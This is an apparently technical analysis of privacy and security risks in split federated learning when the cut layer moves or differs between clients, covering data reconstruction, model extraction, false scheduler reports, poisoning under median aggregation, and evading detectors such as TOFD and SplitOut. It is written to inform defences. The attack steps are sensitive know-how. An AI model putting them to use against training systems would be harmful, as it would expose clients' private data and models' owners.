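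Real attackers are usually biased, because they know what images tend to look like. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, guessing mid-grey for every pixel never gives a mean squared error above 0.25, so an attacker could ignore the smashed data and still beat a bound of 1. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound fails for biased attackers, but they found that reconstructions still tended to be worse when dFIL was lower.

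The experiments used three cuts of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who knew the client-side weights and favored smooth images when reconstructing inputs. The table shows the model's accuracy, which was 93.1% without protection. The improved version adds a compression layer at the cut and trains the model to need less noise for the same dFIL.

| Cut | 1/dFIL = 1, noise only | 1/dFIL = 1, improved | 1/dFIL = 10, noise only | 1/dFIL = 10, improved |
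|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 10.3% | 24.3% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| After block 4 | 58.8% | 92.0% | 17.8% | 86.9% |
| After block 6 | 93.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 90.2% |

At 1/dFIL = 10, the attack failed at every cut. With weaker protection, both the cut and dFIL affected whether the images were recognisable, so two cuts with the same dFIL can differ in privacy. With the cut after block 6, the attack failed at every dFIL value, so the extra noise was unnecessary against this attacker.

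At the shallowest cut, the noise destroyed the model's accuracy, whereas P3SL kept 90% accuracy even though several clients added heavy noise at shallow cuts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two systems defend against very different attackers. P3SL defends against UnSplit, in which the attacker has to guess the client's weights, so moderate noise may be enough to stop it. The attacker in Maeng and colleagues' test already had the weights. Maeng and colleagues also tested only *split inference*, in which the client uses a finished model. During training, a client sends smashed data for the same image many times, so a server could average out some of the noise.

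*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) uses Fisher information to approximate Shannon information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

### Where depth is a poor guide

A deeper cut usually makes passive reconstruction of images harder, but some kinds of leakage barely depend on depth. Fan and colleagues also tested *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the client's training data. The attacker trains a model to imitate the client's and uses it to learn how models respond to examples they were trained on. The attack was right 75% to 77% of the time at all ten cuts, compared with 50% for guessing, so holding more layers gave the client no useful protection against this attack.

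The attack's success fell to about 50% with regularisation, which penalises large weights and so discourages memorising, and also when the attacker's model and the client's were at different stages of training. The second result should not reassure clients much, because the server takes part in every epoch and knows how far training has gone.

The effect of a deeper cut also depends on the kind of model. The BiSR attack recovered text from language models almost as well at deeper cuts as at shallower ones, and in Stable Diffusion a deeper cut can make the client send more data.

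Newer attacks can make a previously safe depth unsafe. *What Your Features Reveal* presents FIA-Flow, which learns to invert smashed data from a small number of images paired with their activations. It produced more faithful images than earlier attacks at various layers of five networks, including ResNet and the object detector YOLO11. Its developers conclude that the threat is more severe than earlier work recognised. To use FIA-Flow, an SFL server would need such pairs, which it could make if it had the client-side weights.

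## Attacks that a moving or unequal cut makes possible

When the cut moves, layers pass between client and server. When clients have different cuts, some hold layers that others never receive. Either could allow attacks that don't exist with one fixed cut. A search on 4 December 2026 found no published experiment testing an attack on a changing or unequal partition, but it covered only the top results of five queries, so such an experiment may exist.

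The claims below therefore rest on three kinds of evidence. A claim is *demonstrated* if an experiment measured it, *implied* if experiments with fixed cuts suggest it, and *derived* if it follows from the protocol or arithmetic but has not been tested. Unlabeled claims are derived.

### One shallow round is enough

If a client trains for 99 rounds with a deep cut and one round with a shallow cut, the server can still receive shallow smashed data for every example, because SFL clients usually go through all their data in every round. The server can save that data and attack it later. The client's exposure therefore depends on its shallowest cut, not its average cut.

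If the weights stayed the same, a server that had the layer-3 output for an image would learn nothing more from the layer-5 output, because the layer-5 output is a function of the layer-3 output. This assumes that the client adds no noise and uses no dropout or random cropping. In real training the weights change, so activations from other rounds may reveal a little more, but they can't remove the information the server received in the shallow round.

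Fan and colleagues measured a feature similarity of 0.53 for UnSplit's reconstructions from VGG16 at the first cut and 0.37 at the tenth. If a client spent one epoch at the first cut and the rest at the tenth, the similarity should still reach about 0.53, because UnSplit attacks each activation map separately and one epoch supplies them all. FORA and SDAR need many batches, so a single shallow round would be harder to exploit with them. But if 100 clients with 50,000 images between them all move to a shallow cut at once, one round gives the server 50,000 activation maps from similar weights.

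Noise makes repeated rounds matter. If the client adds fresh, independent noise with standard deviation *σ* every time, the server can average *n* views of the same example at the same cut and reduce the noise to

*σ*/√*n*

In Fan and colleagues' system, P3SL, clients at the first cut added noise of 2.15. Averaging 100 views would reduce the noise to 0.215, close to the 0.2 that Fan and colleagues considered enough at the fifth cut. Averaging helps the server only if the activations hardly change between views, so it would work best late in training.

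Deeper views also become useful once there is noise, because each one comes with a different random error. A server that knows the client-side weights can look for a single image *x̂* that fits everything it has received, by minimising

Σ*_t* ‖*g_t*(*x̂*) − *z_t*‖²/*σ_t*²

Here *g_t* is the client-side model in round *t*, whatever its depth, *z_t* is the noisy smashed data from that round, and *σ_t* is the amount of noise. Dividing by *σ_t*² gives more weight to rounds with less noise.

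The simplest countermeasure is a minimum cut depth that holds in every round. In P3SL, the server sets only a maximum, and clients may choose any cut from the first up to that maximum. However, a minimum would exclude some weak devices, such as the Raspberry Pi in Fan and colleagues' tests that could run only the first cut.

A minimum depth doesn't protect against repeated noisy views of the same example, so the client also needs a privacy budget for each example. *Decentralized Proactive Model Offloading and Resource Allocation for Split and Federated Learning* (2024) describes a scheduler that accounts for the risk of data leakage. A separate limit for each round would still let the same example through every time, so the client has to keep a running total for each example and stop using it once its budget is used up.

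Maeng and colleagues' measure, diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL), suits this purpose because the leakage from independent releases adds up, even across different cuts. It is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so keeping the same total over 200 rounds takes √200, or about 14, times as much noise in each round as a single release would need. In their tests, even a single release with moderate protection after the first convolution reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing.

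A budget based on differential privacy needs to know how much the smashed data can differ between two images, and this varies with the cut. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* uses a technique that would help. The client shrinks any activation vector longer than *c* to length *c* before adding Gaussian noise:

*z* ← *z* · min(1, *c*/‖*z*‖)

Two vectors clipped to norm *c* are at most 2*c* apart at any cut, so one noise formula would cover every cut. The clinical study presents its own clipping and noise as an engineering control, not a formal guarantee.

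Clients could also avoid the averaging problem by adding noise to each image once, storing the noisy copy and training only on that. Everything they send afterwards is computed from the noisy copy, so the server can at best recover that copy, however the cut moves. The drawback is lower accuracy, since Pham and colleagues found that noise on the images harms the model more than noise at the cut.

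### Layers that change hands

In the two-server protocol without collusion, the main server has no client-side weights. If the cut moves from layer 5 to layer 3, the main server receives the weights of layers 4 and 5. It may still have smashed data from before the move, which clients computed with nearly the same weights. It can work backwards from that data through layers 4 and 5, and has to guess only the first three layers. Even a client that left before the cut moved would lose some of its protection.

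Experiments with fixed cuts imply that sharing client-side weights is risky. *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing* (2022) proposes a version of split learning in which clients do not share their weights, and reports up to 50% less leakage of client data. The effect might be much larger or smaller when only a few layers are transferred.

If a client hands over its optimiser state along with its layers, the server could learn about the client's latest batches as well as the result of its training, because Adam's state includes running averages that summarise recent gradients. Sending the layers without the optimiser state avoids this.

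A server could also take over only the average of the clients' layers, using secure aggregation to hide the individual copies. Unequal cuts weaken this protection because fewer clients train some layers. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in federated learning when clients train different parts of a model. Some parameters may have only one contributor, so their sum is that client's update. In P3SL's main test, only two of seven clients went beyond the fifth cut. If two such clients used secure aggregation and one of them worked with the server, they could subtract that client's update from the sum to recover the other's. The server should therefore not take over a layer until enough clients have trained it to hide each one's contribution.

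Moving the cut deeper puts the model's owner at risk, because the client can keep copies of the extra layers it receives. If the cut in an 11-layer model starts at layer 3, moves to 8, and ends at 5, the client holds up-to-date versions of layers 1 to 5 and can keep old copies of layers 6 to 8. Only three layers remain to be copied. With VGG-11's standard layer sizes for small images, the first eight layers contain about 95% of the weights.

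The client's best plan is probably to save all eight layers from the last round at the deepest cut, because layers from the same round work together, and to train three new layers on its own labelled images. Results with a fixed cut imply that this would work well if the client saved the layers late in training. In fine-tuning tests by Li, Rakin and colleagues, a client with 1,000 images replaced five server-side layers and lost less than two points of accuracy.

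Li, Chen and colleagues found that gradient-based extraction works badly while the model is still changing. A client that has received the layers doesn't need to estimate them, because it has exact copies from the round in which it received them. To imitate the final model for adversarial examples, however, it would still have to correct for later changes.

A moving cut exposes more than its average position suggests. If it moves between layers 3 and 8, the clients' data are about as exposed as with a cut at 3, and the model is about as exposed as with a cut at 8. Colluding clients can share the layers they have received, so the model's exposure to them depends on the deepest cut that any of them has ever had.

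The owner therefore needs a maximum depth that never rises during training. P3SL's maximum cut would work if the server kept it fixed. Hiding the extra layers in secure hardware on the client is less practical. In *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) use an isolated area of the device's processor that even a compromised operating system can't read. This area typically has 3 to 5 megabytes of memory. Each of VGG-11's layers 6 to 8 has about 2.4 million weights, which take up 9.4 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, so not even one of these layers would fit.

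### False reports to the scheduler

A scheduler that assigns more layers to faster devices gives clients a reason to lie about their speed. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes dishonest clients that exaggerate their capabilities so that the server selects them for training. With dynamic partitioning, a client that does this could also receive a larger part of the model.

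Experiments with fixed cuts imply that an attacker benefits from holding more layers. In tests by Khan and colleagues, weight poisoning did more damage at deeper cuts, and Zahir Ismail and Shukla found that false labels usually did too. A deeper cut also makes the model easier to copy.

A server that times every round should soon catch a client that lied about its speed, but only if the client does the extra work. Moving VGG-11's cut from the third layer to the sixth raises the client's share of the computation from 26% to 87%, so the client takes more than three times as long to compute each batch. A malicious client could avoid this delay by inventing plausible smashed data without running most of its layers, or the attacker could rent a fast machine and report its speed truthfully.

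A client could even get more layers by slowing its connection. In VGG16, the smashed data at Fan and colleagues' tenth cut is an eighth the size of that at the first, so a scheduler designed to reduce traffic may move the cut deeper when a connection is slow. The server would measure the connection correctly but couldn't tell that the client had slowed it on purpose.

*Remote attestation* could confirm some of the measurements. It lets a server check that a device is running particular code inside its secure hardware, and Ait Messaoud and colleagues suggest using it to check that federated clients run the right training code. TrustZone has no built-in support for remote attestation, so it needs additional software or a separate chip. Attestation could also show that a speed test ran correctly, but not that the device will stay that fast or that nobody is slowing its connection on purpose.

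Limiting what a client can gain from any report would be more reliable. The server could base the cut on timings from several rounds, move it only one step at a time, and give new clients few layers. These measures don't stop a patient attacker with good hardware, so the maximum depth must still be one at which the owner can tolerate a malicious client.

A dishonest server that schedules the cuts, or someone who has broken into it, could also give one client a shallow cut for a single round and save the smashed data. Detectors such as SplitGuard and SplitOut would not detect this, because the server still returns correct gradients. To the client, the change would look like an ordinary response to a busy network.

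P3SL seems to rule this out, because clients choose their own cuts, but the server still has several ways to influence the choice.

- It sets the maximum cut. A maximum of 1 leaves every client with only the shallowest cut.
- It supplies the list of noise levels and could make them too low.
- It reports the model's accuracy. A shortfall of five percentage points lowers the noise by 10%, so ten false reports in a row would reduce the noise to 35% of its original level.

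Other software on the client might have the same effect without access to the training program. A malicious app could heat the device by keeping the processor busy, which in P3SL would push the device towards a shallower cut.

A client can protect itself by enforcing its own limits on depth and noise and leaving the round if it cannot meet them. It should set those limits by testing attacks on its own images, as clients do in Wang, Zhu and Li's method before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, instead of relying on the server's estimates. This only works if the server's operator can't change the limits through a software update.

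A scheduler can't always find a cut that satisfies both the clients and the model owner. For example, the clients may insist on holding at least six layers of VGG-11 to protect their images, while the owner allows them at most three to limit model extraction.

### When a minority controls a layer

With unequal cuts, fewer clients hold the deeper layers, so a small group of clients can control those layers. Robust aggregation may not prevent this, because it usually assumes that only a minority of the layer copies it combines are malicious.

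*FedPLT* (2026) describes a form of federated learning in which weaker devices train only parts of the model. The server averages each part over the clients that trained it, weighted by their amounts of data. If an SFL system used the same rule, malicious clients could have more influence over a layer than their share of all clients. For example, suppose there are ten clients with equal data, and two of the three that hold layer 5 are malicious. Those two are 20% of all clients but have two thirds of the weight in the average for layer 5.

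The median doesn't help, because it is the middle of three values and two of them are malicious. The server also trains copies of layer 5 for clients with shallower cuts, and including these can restore an honest majority, depending on how the server counts them. In the table, the honest copies of one weight are all close to 1, and both malicious clients upload 5.

| Copies of layer 5 that go into the median | Honest copies | Malicious copies | Result |
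|---|---|---|---|
| The three clients' uploads | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Uploads, plus one shared server copy | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Uploads, plus the shared server copy counted seven times | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Uploads, plus a separate server copy for each of the other seven clients | 8 | 2 | About 1 |

With an even number of copies, the median is the average of the middle two. A single shared copy is therefore nearly useless here, because the attackers can still move the result as far as they like by uploading a larger number.

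The attack fails if the server counts the shared copy once for each client without the layer, much as P3SL does when it averages. But this also discards honest clients' updates, because seven of the ten values are then identical and the median is always the server's copy, whatever the three clients upload.

Keeping a separate server copy for each client, as in SFL-V1, avoids this waste. Every layer then has one copy per client, wherever the cuts are, so the malicious share returns to 20%. A malicious client with a shallow cut could still corrupt its server-trained copy through smashed data and labels, but it couldn't set those weights directly.

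An honest majority doesn't guarantee good accuracy. Xie and Lyu showed that with a fixed cut and, again, two malicious clients out of ten, weight poisoning reduced accuracy on MNIST from 93.8% to 62.9% under median aggregation. Pooling would therefore return the system to the protection of a fixed cut, which may be weak.

Pooling also requires one SFL server to send its copies of layer 5 to the other. It is safer for the main server to send its copies to the fed server, which has no smashed data to attack. If the fed server instead sent the clients' copies to the main server, the main server would gain weights that help it reconstruct the clients' data.

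Attackers will sometimes get such a majority by chance, without false reports. If the scheduler picks three of the ten clients at random to hold layer 5, the probability that both malicious clients are among them is 8/120, or one in 15. Over 200 rounds, that would happen about 13 times.

Federated learning has a similar problem when only some clients take part in each round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that malicious clients can be a majority in some rounds, and most existing robust methods then fail. It proposes an aggregation method that prevents such majorities. An SFL server might do something similar by also counting the last copy of layer 5 from clients that held it earlier, although old copies would become less useful as the model changed.

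A simpler rule is to require at least 2*m* + 1 copies of each layer, the minimum the median needs to withstand *m* malicious clients. For two malicious clients, that is five copies. If fewer clients hold a layer and the server has no copies to add, it can leave that layer unchanged for the round.

### Detectors without a reference

Some detectors, such as TOFD, compare new smashed data with a record from earlier rounds. Moving the cut makes that record unreliable for comparison. If the cut moves from layer 3 to layer 5, for example, both the number of values and what each value represents change.

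TOFD would not necessarily reject every client, because Xie and colleagues compare each client's distance from the record with the median for all clients, and a change that affects all clients equally moves the median too. The greater danger is that the filter misses poisoned data. Suppose clean data from the new cut lies 50 units from the old record, and an attacker shifts its data by 3 units at right angles to the line between them. The attacker's distance from the record rises only to √(50² + 3²), or about 50.09, although the same shift might have been obvious against an up-to-date record.

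If only some clients move to a new cut, the opposite error is more likely. Honest clients that moved because their Wi-Fi improved or their processors overheated may look unusual when most others are still at the old cut, and the filter would then reject them.

The record recovers if the cut stays in place. TOFD gives new data a weight of 20% in each round, so the old data still accounts for about half of the record after three rounds and 11% after ten. Attackers could time their poisoning for this period, and those who can trigger a new cut with false reports could choose when the period begins. Any poison that the filter accepts would also enter the new record.

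Keeping a separate record for each cut would solve much of this, because the server could reuse the layer-3 record when the cut returned to layer 3. But each record would be out of date by the time its cut was used again, and a cut that had never been used would have no record. Grouping the clients by cut also makes the groups smaller, so two malicious clients may again be a majority at one depth.

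The server could instead compare all the smashed data at the same depth. If clients have cuts at layers 3, 5 and 8, it can pass the shallower smashed data through its own layers up to layer 8, which the forward pass requires anyway, and keep one record there. It would only have to finish the check before using the data to update any weights.

The shared space in *When Is Shallow Enough?* is another possible common reference. The system aligns activations there using *prototypes*, typical representations of each class. This alignment is meant to improve training rather than detect attacks, and the results cover ordinary accuracy on four image datasets. Using it as a filter might backfire, because pulling every example towards its class could also make poisoned ones look normal.

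Clients that check the server have the same problem. The honest gradients that a SplitOut client collects at one cut don't directly show what honest gradients look like at another, so a dishonest server could move the cut to escape a detector that was about to flag it. The client can prepare for this with little extra work, because the brief training that SplitOut already requires produces gradients at every layer, and the client could save examples for all the cuts at once. It could also refuse to change its cut more than once every few rounds.

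### Choosing the cut at random

The argument about the shallowest round suggests that making the cut unpredictable would do little to protect the clients' data. The server receives the smashed data whatever the cut is, and it has to know the cut to run the remaining layers, so it doesn't need to predict it. Three separate queries found no test in split learning of whether unpredictable cuts make attacks harder.

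Suppose a client picks one of ten cuts at random in each round. The probability that it avoids the first cut for *T* rounds is 0.9*^T*, which is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after 50. Over 200 rounds, it would send each example's activations from the first cut about 20 times. A fixed cut at layer 5 would never reveal that much, although the random cuts are about as deep on average.

Noise changes the comparison slightly. With 20 views at the first cut, the server could reduce the noise there by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 14 for 200 views if the cut were fixed at that point. Random cuts are therefore safer than always using the shallowest one, but requiring a deeper minimum cut would be simpler and safer than either.

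Random cuts might slow down attacks that need many batches from the same layers, such as SDAR and FORA, which would get only a tenth as much smashed data from each cut. This advantage may be small, because different cuts share many of the same layers. The server could build one substitute for the first ten layers and use the smashed data from each cut to train the substitute's layers up to that cut.

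Moving the cut is more useful as a defence when the attacker sees only part of the system. *Defending Model Extraction Attacks with Probabilistic Isolation* (Baxter, 2023) presents Jigsaw, which divides a neural network among machines in a data centre and keeps changing the division. Jigsaw protects the model against *side-channel attacks*, which infer what a computer is doing from traces such as timing or memory use. By the time an attacker has learned something about one machine, the layer they were watching may have moved.

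Jigsaw, an alternative to trusted hardware, has weaker guarantees but performs better on large models. It uses a search algorithm to find random divisions of the network that don't slow it down too much. Baxter's thesis reports that an attack takes more time and resources, which gives other systems a better chance of detecting it. That helps when the attacker's information goes out of date, but a patient's scan is just as sensitive after the cut has moved. Jigsaw also protects a model from outsiders, whereas an SFL client receives its layers openly and can keep a copy of each one.

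Ait Messaoud and colleagues ran the closest measured test of moving protection. Their system, GradSec, is for standard federated learning and hides some layers' gradients from an attacker who controls the client's device. It can protect the same layers in every round or move the protection from layer to layer. They tested both options against an attack that uses gradients to infer a private property of participants' data, such as gender. The network under attack had five layers and was trained on photographs of faces.

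The table gives the attack's AUC, which measures how well the attack separates data with the property from data without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Protected layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Two, always the same | 0.99 |
| Four, always the same | 0.85 |
| Two, moving between rounds | 0.78 |
| Three, moving between rounds | 0.77 |
| Four, moving between rounds | 0.80 |

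Moving the protection helped, and protecting two moving layers worked better than protecting four fixed ones. Ait Messaoud and colleagues had searched for the position probabilities that worked best against the attack, so some positions were more likely than others. They simulated the protection by deleting the hidden gradients from the attacker's data. The attacker filled the gaps with average values, so an attacker who handled missing data better might recover some of the lost accuracy.

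This attack has to collect gradients over many rounds. Ait Messaoud and colleagues used fixed protection against attacks that need only one round, including image reconstruction. Hiding the second layer was enough to blur the reconstructed images, and moving the protection away from that layer would have left some rounds exposed. A random cut in SFL also leaves some rounds exposed. Even in the other rounds, it doesn't completely hide any example, since the client always sends the server some version of it.

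Shabbir and colleagues similarly find that changes to the cut in general can reduce exposure but rarely give full or provable privacy by themselves, and they recommend combining them with stronger defences. If an operator wants random cuts, all of them should be at least as deep as the clients' minimum and no deeper than the owner's maximum. The server shouldn't draw the random cut alone, because a client can't tell a random shallow cut from a deliberate one. The client and server could each commit to a secret number, then reveal the numbers and use their sum to select the cut.
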